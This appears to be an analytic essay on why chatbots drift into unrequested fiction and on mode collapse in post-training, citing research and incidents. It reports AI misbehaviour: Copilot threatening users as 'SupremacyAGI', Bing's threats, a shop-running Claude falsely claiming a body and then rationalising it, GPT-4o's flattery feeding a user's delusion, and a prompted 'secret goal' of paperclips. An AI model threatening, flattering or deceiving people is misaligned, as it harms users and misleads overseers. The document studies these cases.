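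Two examples illustrate the second premise. A writer for Understanding AI gave 143 words of a colleague's article to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and the model named the colleague as the author, although he had written the article after the model's release. In February 2024, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that he didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, or the law that made him worship it, and asked if he could still call it Copilot. Neither the name nor the law existed. Copilot typically replied to this prompt that it was the user's superior and master, and when users argued, it threatened them with torture and death. One false presupposition was enough to make it act like a tyrannical computer from science fiction. Microsoft patched it within days.

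Copilot's case also supports the conclusion, but an odd input doesn't always lead to another character. When a user asks a chatbot to repeat one word many times, the output can eventually degenerate into something like raw training text. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a programmer's placeholder as a prompt, it replied with the rest of a Python script. Marks and colleagues interpret both as cases where the model stops playing the Assistant and goes back to continuing a document, which may leave it with no speaker at all.

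The "hi" stories look like a different sort of counterexample to the persona selection model, because the cheerful narrator still sounds like the Assistant even though the conversation is extremely odd. A defender can answer that we should expect the Assistant here. A friendly and slightly desperate Assistant might well start a story when a user only says "hi", and those messages may not be much evidence for any other speaker.

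That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the Assistant had vanished, the same defender could have said that the odd messages selected someone else. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* raised this objection to most of the paper's evidence, citing a well-known result in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it then expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this result by saying that people who sabotage code tend to be malicious. The commenter replied that most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could have explained a harmless model equally well.

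One of the post's authors answered that the training examples looked egregious rather than careless, and pointed to a cleaner case. Models trained to use outdated names for birds started answering as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. The commenter admitted that this was harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. Nobody seems to have made any for unrequested fiction. Someone could write down which openings should produce a narrator and which a first-person character, and then test them on a model.

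The "hi" stories may also fit the theory in another way. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model simulates a whole story with the Assistant as one of its characters, so that the plot shapes what happens to the Assistant without the Assistant planning it. Their example is a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a helpful character slowly becomes corrupt. Sharan Maiya, a researcher on character training, told Understanding AI that he thinks of conversations as "a huge experiment in narrative coherence". This view could explain the climaxes at round numbers, because a long count upwards leads readers to expect one. It could also explain the vending-machine runs, where a failed business and a stream of identical reminders already sound like the start of a bleak short story. But a plot that shapes events is an even more flexible explanation than a change of character, and would need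 the same kind of test.

### A shopkeeper in a blazer

The clearest case of unmarked fiction comes from Project Vend, a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop. The model told a customer that it would deliver products "in person" and that it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie" (quoted in Marks et al.). It later explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

The claim is in the first person and implies that the speaker has a body. Nothing framed it as fiction, and a customer might have waited at the counter because of it. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the many human characters in the training text. Almost every shopkeeper in that text is a person who wears clothes and can carry a box, so a model writing a shopkeeper's lines will sometimes write things that only a human could truthfully say.

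The April Fool's explanation is weak evidence of why the model made the claim. As with the object in twenty questions, the model may have produced the explanation only when it needed one, by finding something that fitted the conversation so far. A joke fits well at the start of April, so it could simply be the next event in the story. Better evidence of a prank would be private reasoning, written before the claim, in which the model planned to fool the customer, since a person who plays a prank knows about it beforehand.

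Shanahan and colleagues offer a test that doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. They distinguish false statements that a model just makes up from statements that are false "in good faith". Their example of good faith is a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup and which still names France as the champions. To tell the two apart, one regenerates the reply many times. If the model is making things up, the answers will vary widely in meaning, but if it has learned something false, they will stay much the same. (A deceptive character might also give a steady answer, but would have to tell different lies to people who know different things, so asking in several roles can expose it.)

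On this test, a blazer in one reply, a cardigan in the next and a denial in the third would mean that the model had invented the outfit on the spot. A navy blazer every time is harder to interpret. The model has no clothes, so it can't have learned a true or outdated fact about them, but it may default to one outfit for shopkeepers. Shanahan and colleagues designed the test for base models, and post-training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, as Kwon and Zou's metaphors about time suggested. With a modern assistant, a wide spread of answers is still good evidence of invention, but a narrow one doesn't show that the model answered in good faith.

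Users would need such tests less if models said when they had started to role-play. There's a good argument that they should, because the start can be almost impossible to notice. Suppose a user asks for a design for a perpetual-motion machine, and the model explains that physics rules one out. The user tells it to design one anyway and to invent a new force if necessary. The model writes "Challenge accepted" and produces three pages of confident engineering. When the user finds a mistake, the model apologises and supplies a revised design that is also impossible.

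This user's order to invent a force comes close to a request for fiction, but someone who sincerely believes in the machine could send exactly the same message and would read the reply as engineering. One sentence before the design, saying that it is imaginary, would hardly bother a user who wanted fiction and might save a believer a great deal of money.

Missing labels also cause trouble for people who study models. A screenshot of a chatbot describing painful memories of its training means little without the earlier messages, because one of them may have prompted the model to play a suffering machine.

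### Agreement and plain error

A simpler explanation for some unmarked fiction may be that the model agrees with the user. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT about pi and then remarked that scientists seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world". GPT-4o called this incredibly insightful. According to Understanding AI, Brooks developed a mathematical framework over the following weeks, and the chatbot suggested it could break all known computer encryption and make him a millionaire. None of this was true, but by then Brooks was writing to computer scientists to warn them.

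To an outside reader, this has a hero, a discovery and a growing danger. But the model could have written it without a plot, just by approving of each new message from Brooks, whose messages would have supplied the rest. Agreement can also change the model's character, because each flattering reply makes it more likely that the character speaking is a flatterer. Understanding AI connects the case with persona drift on these grounds, but says it's difficult to be sure.

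A tendency to agree with the user explains Brooks's case better than it explains the vending machines. An agreeable model would have continued when told to, but Sonnet refused. The blazer claim doesn't look like agreement either, unless the customer had first suggested that the shopkeeper was a person.

Models also make plain errors, some very unlike human ones, such as miscounting the R's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare a mistake like that to one by a novelist who has a character say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist believes it. Ignorance can't explain every error, though. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then took that answer back. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor following contradictory stage directions. They guess that the model portrays the Assistant both as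 someone who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no sums and as someone knowledgeable.

A story can easily begin with an error, as when the vending agents assumed that goods had already arrived. A model that has simply made an error should correct itself when it sees contrary evidence, while a model that is telling a story is more likely to work the evidence into the plot. Sonnet should have taken the continuing fee as a sign that the business was still open, but it treated the fee as proof of a theft. Judging by the printed messages, error best explains the first false belief, and role-play best explains the later ones.

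An agreeable model would react to correction in a third way, by accepting it at once and then making up something new that the user might prefer, as in the perpetual-motion example. An experimenter could test for this by taking a model that has just made a false claim and, in separate runs, correcting it, praising it or replying neutrally. If the model elaborates on the false claim only after praise, it is probably trying to agree with the user. If it does so even after a clear correction, it is probably continuing a story.

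### Loneliness, dread and stories about machines

Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview's "hi" stories often touch on loneliness, and the agent in Gemini's story stared listlessly into a digital void. These themes might reflect something about the model, but they might also come from the conventions of fiction, where machines that talk about themselves are often lonely, frightened or dangerous.

"A state of the model" can mean either a feeling, which no transcript can establish, or an internal condition that changes what the model does next, whether or not the model feels anything. Marks and colleagues mention a possible example of the second. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, it sometimes wrote as though it were panicking, and its reasoning got worse at the same time. This is some evidence of such a condition, but being stuck in the game could have caused both the panicky language and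 the worse reasoning.

The best evidence that such confessions follow genre convention comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the stock example of a disastrous goal in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded a wish to make paperclips. The model filled in the most famous example of an AI's secret goal, and a confession of loneliness could come from the genre in the same way.

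Shanahan and colleagues give a similar explanation for the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 reportedly threatened users, declared its love for them and complained about its existence. Love triangles and rogue computers are familiar plots, so a model in a suitable conversation will play the rejected lover or the computer that fights for its survival. They go further and say that there is "no-one at home", but the role-play account by itself shows only that a model could write such things without feeling them.

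A model's own mistakes can also push a story towards dread. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), janus found that characters in GPT-3's stories sometimes came to suspect that they were characters being written by some kind of machine. This happened most often after GPT-3 had made an error, such as putting a mobile phone in a Victorian novel, probably because the phone fits a story about a faulty simulation better than an ordinary Victorian one. An agent whose stockroom doesn't match its emails is in a similar position, and "something is wrong with my world" is a natural way to continue.

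Still, a story can follow convention and also reflect the model's internal state. To write a lonely pigeon well, a model has to represent loneliness somehow, and that representation affects the words that follow. Models use the same features for the Assistant as for other characters, so finding a loneliness feature active during the Hi Garden story wouldn't settle whether the loneliness was the Assistant's or the pigeon's. The feature would also be active during a requested story about a lonely lighthouse keeper. It would be more interesting to find it active at the second "hi", before any story had begun, or in an unrelated task afterwards.

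Asking the model what it is doing gives even weaker evidence. A few features exist only in post-trained models, and some of these relate to answering questions about the model's emotions, so its answer may reflect how a developer wanted it to respond.

An easy first step would be to change the premise. Researchers could ask a model for stories about a human receptionist who hears "hi" from the same visitor sixty times, and count how many are about loneliness. If the rate is about the same as in the unrequested stories, the premise accounts for the theme and the model's own situation adds nothing. A much more expensive experiment would change the training text. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding good examples made it behave better.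 Researchers could similarly train a model on far fewer stories about lonely robots. If it wrote cheerful serials in reply to the same greetings, convention would be the better explanation.

On present evidence, the genre and the premise are enough to predict these themes. The coin-flip test could change that. Researchers would stop a "hi" conversation at the twentieth message and have the user flip a coin to decide whether to send eighty more or bring a real problem. If the model consistently put more probability on the real problem, and its base model didn't, that would suggest a preference that exists outside the story. But the model might prefer a task only because it has learned to be useful, not because it is lonely.

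## What mode collapse is and how training produces it

If the premise of a "hi" conversation largely determines what its story is about, the model may be producing much the same story for everyone, which would be mode collapse. Researchers can explain fairly well how training can cause it, but they disagree about which stage of training is mostly responsible and how much of the lost variety a better prompt can restore.

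### Why one transcript can't show it

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, meaning an outcome or group of similar outcomes that is more likely than those around it. A collection of handwritten digits has at least ten modes, one for each digit. Researchers first observed mode collapse in image generators called generative adversarial networks, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) recount in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. One network makes pictures, and another classifies pictures as real or generated. The first network is trained only to make pictures that the second classifies as real, so it can do well for a while by drawing convincing sevens and nothing else. Each seven may be flawless, so the problem shows up only in a large batch, where the other digits are missing.

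For a language model, the modes are groups of similar texts, such as all the stories in which a lonely animal finds a friend. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for getting more varied answers, show collapse in a model that picks rock in 99 out of 100 games when asked to play rock paper scissors. The entropy of its choices is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if it picked all three moves equally often.

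Low entropy counts as collapse only where many outputs would be acceptable. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France is right, not collapsed. Diagnosing collapse also requires a comparison, usually with the base model or with human writers. The result depends on what one counts, since a hundred stories can differ in nearly every sentence and still have the same plot.

### Random numbers and wedding parties

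The term became popular among people who study language models through janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which borrowed it from image generators. The post compares text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model, with davinci, an older base model. When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it nearly always wrote that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave each next token a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured one number, often 97. Even when the prompt described a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured some outcomes over others.

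Some people suggested to janus that the model only needed a higher temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens with the probabilities the model computes, and higher temperatures make those probabilities more even. At 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they began with the same template but quickly turned into word salad. Changing the prompt sometimes worked much better. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter printing a random number, the numbers were fairly evenly distributed.

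The post's most striking case came second-hand from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. He told janus about a model that the company had accidentally overtrained to write text with a positive mood, as scored by another model. The model's text ended up at a wedding party whatever opening the researchers gave it. It usually got there by a reasonable sequence of events, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The researchers took all their openings from a fiction dataset, and janus gives neither transcripts nor rates.

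The scoring model probably scored weddings higher than any other happy event. Someone who read only one of these texts would have seen a story with a cheerful ending. So when a model drifts into unrequested fiction, a plot turn can itself be the collapsed output, even if it is surprising and departs from the prompt.

In the post's original title, janus blamed mode collapse on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, raters compare pairs of replies, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. But OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way, and janus added a prominent correction and an apology for spreading the mistake after several credible sources pointed it out. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In this case,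 the examples were written by people or picked from other models' best-rated output. Some of those models may have been trained with reinforcement learning, so text-davinci-002 could have copied its habits from them.

A reply in March 2023 argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't cause more collapse than other fine-tuning does. It tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with this method, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across several prompts, the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the trained models', and on one prompt it was the lowest. The reply also re-examined a story prompt about a chatbot's lawyer, where janus had been puzzled that the narrator kept leaving almost at once. The base model davinci produced the same pattern, though it was sampled at a low temperature, which itself reduces variety.

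This was a useful check on a claim that many people had accepted too quickly. But measuring the entropy of one number, or of the next token, would miss the wedding parties, because a model might have a dozen likely ways to continue every sentence and still end every story with a wedding.

### How a small reward gap removes an alternative

The mathematics of reward training does predict collapse under common settings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is often the model as it was before this stage. If q(y) is the probability of output y under the reference model and p(y) is its probability under the model in training, the aim is to maximise

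J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − b · Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

where r(y) is the reward for y and b is the weight of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The best possible p is

p*(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of this formula gives r(y)/b + log q(y) = log p*(y) + log Z, and substituting that into the aim gives

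J(p) = b · log Z − b · Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p*(y))

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so no other p can do better.

For two outputs, Z cancels:

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = (q(y₁) / q(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / b)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer a stray "hi" with a story about talking animals or with a dry remark, and the story receives 0.5 more reward. If b is 0.1, the story becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the remark. If these were the only two options, more than 99% of users would get the story, even though the remark might be only slightly worse.

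*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this formula. Even a perfect algorithm would collapse in this way, so the collapse is not necessarily due to bad exploration or a faulty algorithm. The paper gives a b of 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 makes the higher-reward output about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

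They also point out that when two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, and the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. If the reference model wrote about ducks fifty times as often as about herons, the trained model will too, whatever the value of b.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but that is a very weak guarantee, since hardly any user will ever see an output with a probability of one in 22,000.

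Sinha and colleagues look at how probabilities change during training, without a penalty, and find a further cause. An output's advantage a is its reward minus the current average reward. In their simplified setting, the ratio between two outputs changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

Training multiplies each output's advantage by how often the model already produces that output, so common outputs gain faster. Suppose two equally good stories have probabilities of 40% and 20% and each earns a reward of 1, while a worthless reply has the other 40% and earns 0. The average reward is 0.6, so both stories have an advantage of 0.4. But the first story gets a push of 0.16 and the second only 0.08, so the gap between them widens even though their rewards are equal.

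Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which slightly overstates the case. If all outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and their probabilities don't change. As the worthless reply disappears, the advantages of the good stories shrink, so the drift slows. A penalty also changes the training objective so that, at the optimum, equally good outputs keep their original ratio. But many developers now train with little or no penalty, so the effect could matter in practice. A 2023 post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already suggested that the update rule might cause collapse, and proposed a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

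### Raters prefer what is familiar

None of this explains why one acceptable story would earn more than another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters have a typicality bias, a preference for text that is familiar and easy to process. They measure how typical a reply is by its probability under a base model and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log q(y)

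where r_true is the real quality of the reply and α is the strength of the bias (they also include a noise term). Putting this into the formula for p* gives

p*(y) ∝ q(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/b), with γ = 1 + α/b

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among replies of equal quality, training then raises each reference probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to one. If three stories, from most to least typical, have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ is 3, their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. After rescaling, the shares are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the entropy has fallen from 1.49 to 0.93 bits.

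To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of replies from the HelpSteer dataset. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the reply that was more probable under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is hard to use. Zhang and colleagues estimated α on a scale of helpfulness ratings and average probability per token, so one can't simply divide it by the b of a real training run. Also, two equally correct replies can differ in quality. The one in ordinary prose may be easier to follow, and raters who prefer it for that reason aren't biased. This objection is serious for factual answers but matters less for stories, where it's harder to argue that the most predictable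 one is usually the best.

Rating adds to the problem because a rater who compares two replies can't see what the model told other people. The usual setup doesn't reward the model for varying its stories between users, so the hundredth story about a friendly duck gets the same score as the first.

Raising probabilities to the power γ is much like sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. So if typicality bias were the only cause, a higher temperature should restore the lost variety, but only roughly, because temperature acts on single tokens and the bias acts on whole replies. A higher temperature didn't help when janus tried it on text-davinci-002, although that model had not had reward training itself. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, also found that the loss of variety persists at high temperature in instruction-tuned models. It attributes part of the loss to the markers that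 separate the turns in a chat, which fits Kwon and Zou's metaphors about time.

### The dispute over training stages

The formulas above concern rewards, but text-davinci-002 collapsed after supervised fine-tuning. In theory, supervised training should preserve variety rather than destroy it. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) contains a proof that its loss strongly punishes a model for dropping any kind of output that occurs in the examples. If a kind of story makes up a share s of the examples and a share m of the model's output, the cost of the mismatch is at least

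s · log(s/m) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − m))

which is zero when m = s and grows without limit as m approaches zero.

But the model also learns whatever narrowness the examples have. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what a reply is about from how it is worded. Developers want fine-tuning to change the wording and the manner, but the same examples also teach the model their limited range of subjects. The more closely Springer and colleagues' models fitted the examples, the less varied their output became, and adding more examples made it worse. They also compared released base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with their chat versions. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger chat models mostly wrote less varied ones. (Those chat versions had been through preference training as well, so this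 comparison alone can't show that the supervised stage was responsible.)

Collapse isn't guaranteed, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied output than the data they're meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the examples.

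*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the stages, using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy of the model after each stage. All the versions start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think version first learned from step-by-step reasoning written by only two other models. Training for the Instruct version continued from the Think model after its supervised stage, using examples from a wider range of sources. Both versions then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

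Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Earlier studies attributed mode collapse to different training stages, and these figures help explain why. DPO reduces variety only a little in Think, which has already lost most of it by then, but much more in Instruct, which has kept more. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in poems by Tulu 3, another open model family. The base model scored 45.4% on their measure of variety, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%.

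Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines the collapse. Their figures suggest this but don't prove it, because the Instruct version didn't start from the base model. Its supervised stage used broader data, but it also retrained a model that had already collapsed, and either could explain why the Instruct version recovered some variety. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on examples from two sources and the other on the same number of examples from twenty.

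The high figure for RL-Zero is compatible with the theory that rewards cause collapse, even though Olmo 3's final stage uses no penalty, because the rewards were mostly for things like mathematics and code. On stories, the RL-Zero versions kept about all of the base model's variety and wrote no better than it did, as one would expect if stories weren't rewarded. Where the reward did apply, it could narrow the output a great deal. On school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety in the reinforcement learning stage alone.

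Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because it came from the base model's wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. Stories can't be filtered for correctness, but judges preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Users presumably want that improvement, even if the stories resemble one another.

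The same study answers the objection to measuring entropy token by token. On story prompts, Think's variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. So a model can vary its wording more than before and still tell fewer kinds of story. In the same way, a serial story written in reply to "hi" could look inventive line by line.

### Asking for variety

Zhang and colleagues claim that a prompt can recover much of what training removed. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several replies and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke and a spread of jokes when the user asks for a distribution.

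In creative writing tests, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When asked directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. On the Tulu 3 poems, verbalized sampling kept about 67% of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for direct requests.

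It's less clear that the probabilities themselves help. In Zhang and colleagues' study with human judges, asking the model for a list raised the variety of jokes from 1.83 to 2.93 on a four-point scale, and verbalized sampling raised it to 3.01. Stories and poems gained more from verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities after the plain request and 87.2% after verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling. Much of the benefit may come from the model having its earlier answers in context, since a model that has just written about Elara can avoid writing about her again.

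Karouzos and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that collapse can't be fixed "at inference time alone", meaning by anything done after training. But they tested this by stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered. The answers became less accurate and generally no more varied, although stories became slightly more varied. This rules out the reasoning format as the main cause, but it is little evidence about other prompts. Springer and colleagues did test prompts designed for variety, including a request for several different stories in one reply. These prompts increased variety, but the chat models were still less varied than the base models. Together, these results suggest that much of the variety is still in the model and that prompts can recover some of it.

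This is of limited use for unrequested fiction, because someone who types "hi" won't ask for five possible replies with their probabilities. The company that runs the chatbot could request them behind the scenes and pick one at random, but it would have to decide in advance which conversations need variety.

### Retraining

The alternative is to change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely. By the formula for p*, two outputs are equally likely when they have the same value of r(y) + b · log q(y). If one good story has a reference share of 50%, another has 5%, and b is 0.1, the rarer one needs a reward bonus of 0.1 · log(10), or about 0.23. They report that this improves variety without reducing quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

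Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs, which removes the advantage of being common. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward, so rewards of 2, 1 and 1 lead to probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, standard training put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The method is harder to apply to stories because no two long stories are identical, so it would need a rule for when two stories count as the same outcome. If every new wording counted as a new story, the correction would not make the weddings less frequent.

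Springer and colleagues start much earlier, in pretraining, by adding a short note at the start of each document describing its topic, events and characters. The notes remain during supervised fine-tuning, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it should keep choosing from as broad a range of subjects as before. When it answers a user, the model first writes a note and then a reply that fits it. This reduced the loss of variety by up to a factor of six compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and on stories a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap with its base model. The drawback is that a developer would have to annotate the pretraining data and train a new model from scratch.

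Other methods work on the preference data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that deliberately keeps rare but good replies and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Rewarding surprise carries a risk for chatbots, since it could also favor an unexpected story in the middle of a spreadsheet.

### A narrow habit or a lost ability

A model that always behaves one way by default may still behave differently when instructed. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call this default collapse and distinguish it from a loss of steerability, where the model no longer follows an instruction to take another perspective. They trained three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, on everyday decisions that set one cultural value against its opposite, such as individualism against collectivism. Each training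 run rewarded or demonstrated only one side.

With supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Many could still argue for the other side when told to. With more training they became worse at this, and usually they could no longer recognise which answer expressed the other side. When Dierking and colleagues then trained them only to recognise which side an answer expressed, the models regained much of their ability to argue for the other side when told to, but their default mostly didn't change.

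These experiments used deliberately one-sided data about values, so they don't show how much of its storytelling range an ordinary chatbot loses. But text-davinci-002 seems to fit the same distinction, because it favoured one number when asked for a random one in ordinary conversation and picked numbers fairly evenly when it imitated a Python interpreter. Similarly, a model could answer every string of greetings with a story about a village of talking animals and still write a good courtroom drama when asked.

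## The few stock stories that models fall back on

When a request for a story contains no details, a model very often writes about a lighthouse, even if it can write a good courtroom drama on request. Early in 2026, a software engineer, Daniel May, noticed that people had begun to search Google for "Elias Thorne", a name almost nobody had looked up before late 2025. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that he then asked several chatbots for a story and kept getting similar ones about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. Elias Thorne has also appeared in self-published books and on fake news sites.

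A stock story is a plot, setting or cast that a model produces far more often than human writers do. If models have only a few of these, an unrequested story might simply be one of them.

### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured how common the story is. They gave each of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model) five versions of the same request, such as "Write a story." and "Please tell a story.", 1,000 times per version. The 20,000 stories contain 12.8 million words. Another model listed the first names, settings and professions in each story, and a statistical procedure then picked out a core of 11 words that recur most. At least one of the 11 occurs in 88.3% of the stories.

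The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. The name Elias appears in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. The words "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor" each appear in at most 6.6%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Some coverage has misreported these figures. The summary of IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) states that 88% of stories feature a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne. But a story about a baker called Tom also counts towards the 88.3%, and nearly three quarters of the stories have no Elias.

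Hamilton and Mimno also write that the models differ little. That is fair for the lighthouse, but each model has its own favourite name, as their counts per million words show:

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo | Recent novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

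The last column comes from 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the 11 words in 272,600 amateur stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. The counts for the separate words add up to 1.4% of the number of stories, so at most 1.4% of the stories contain any of them. Fewer than one in a thousand mentions a lighthouse.

This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 11 words are ones models favour, and 11 words chosen to fit the Reddit stories would have covered more than 1.4% of them. The Reddit writers were also answering many different prompts, while the models got five wordings of the same bare request for a story. A fairer test would ask a few thousand people to "write a story" and nothing else. They would probably repeat one another more than novelists do, but it's hard to believe that half would write about a lighthouse.

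### Where the lighthouse might come from

Most companies keep their training data secret, but Olmo's developers publish theirs, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The pretraining data, about 3.9 billion documents, is an unlikely source, since "Elara" occurs 0.7 times per million words in the part marked as literature. They then used a classifier to find the fiction in the post-training data. Of the 78,958 stories it identified, 3,053 (just under 4%) contain at least one of the 11 words.

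The names are much more common in these post-training stories than in novels. Elara occurs 108 times per million words in the training stories, Elias 53 times and Mara 22 times. The order is the same in Olmo's own stories, but the differences in frequency are much larger. Elara is 78 times as common as Mara there, compared with 5 times in the training stories.

The typicality account of mode collapse predicts roughly this, since in that account training raises each probability to a power γ and rescales the results. The ratio of Elara to Mara fits a γ of about 2.7, and that of Elara to Elias fits about 2.8. But three names give only two independent ratios, so the agreement could be chance, and the professions don't fit. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the training stories, yet Olmo writes "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor".

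The lighthouse is even harder to explain. It occurs 10 times per million words in the post-training stories, less than twice its rate in novels, but 1,959 times per million in Olmo's writing. The figure of 3,053 stories may also overstate the size of the source, because it includes any story with a mayor or a baker, and those words are no more common in the post-training stories than in ordinary novels.

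Preference training could have amplified a small number of examples. A core word appears in 3.0% of the stories in the supervised examples, 8.0% of those in the data for direct preference optimisation and 10.9% of those in the data for reinforcement learning. Under the formula for reward training, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward advantage of about 0.5 would raise one kind of story from 4% of a model's output to 88%.

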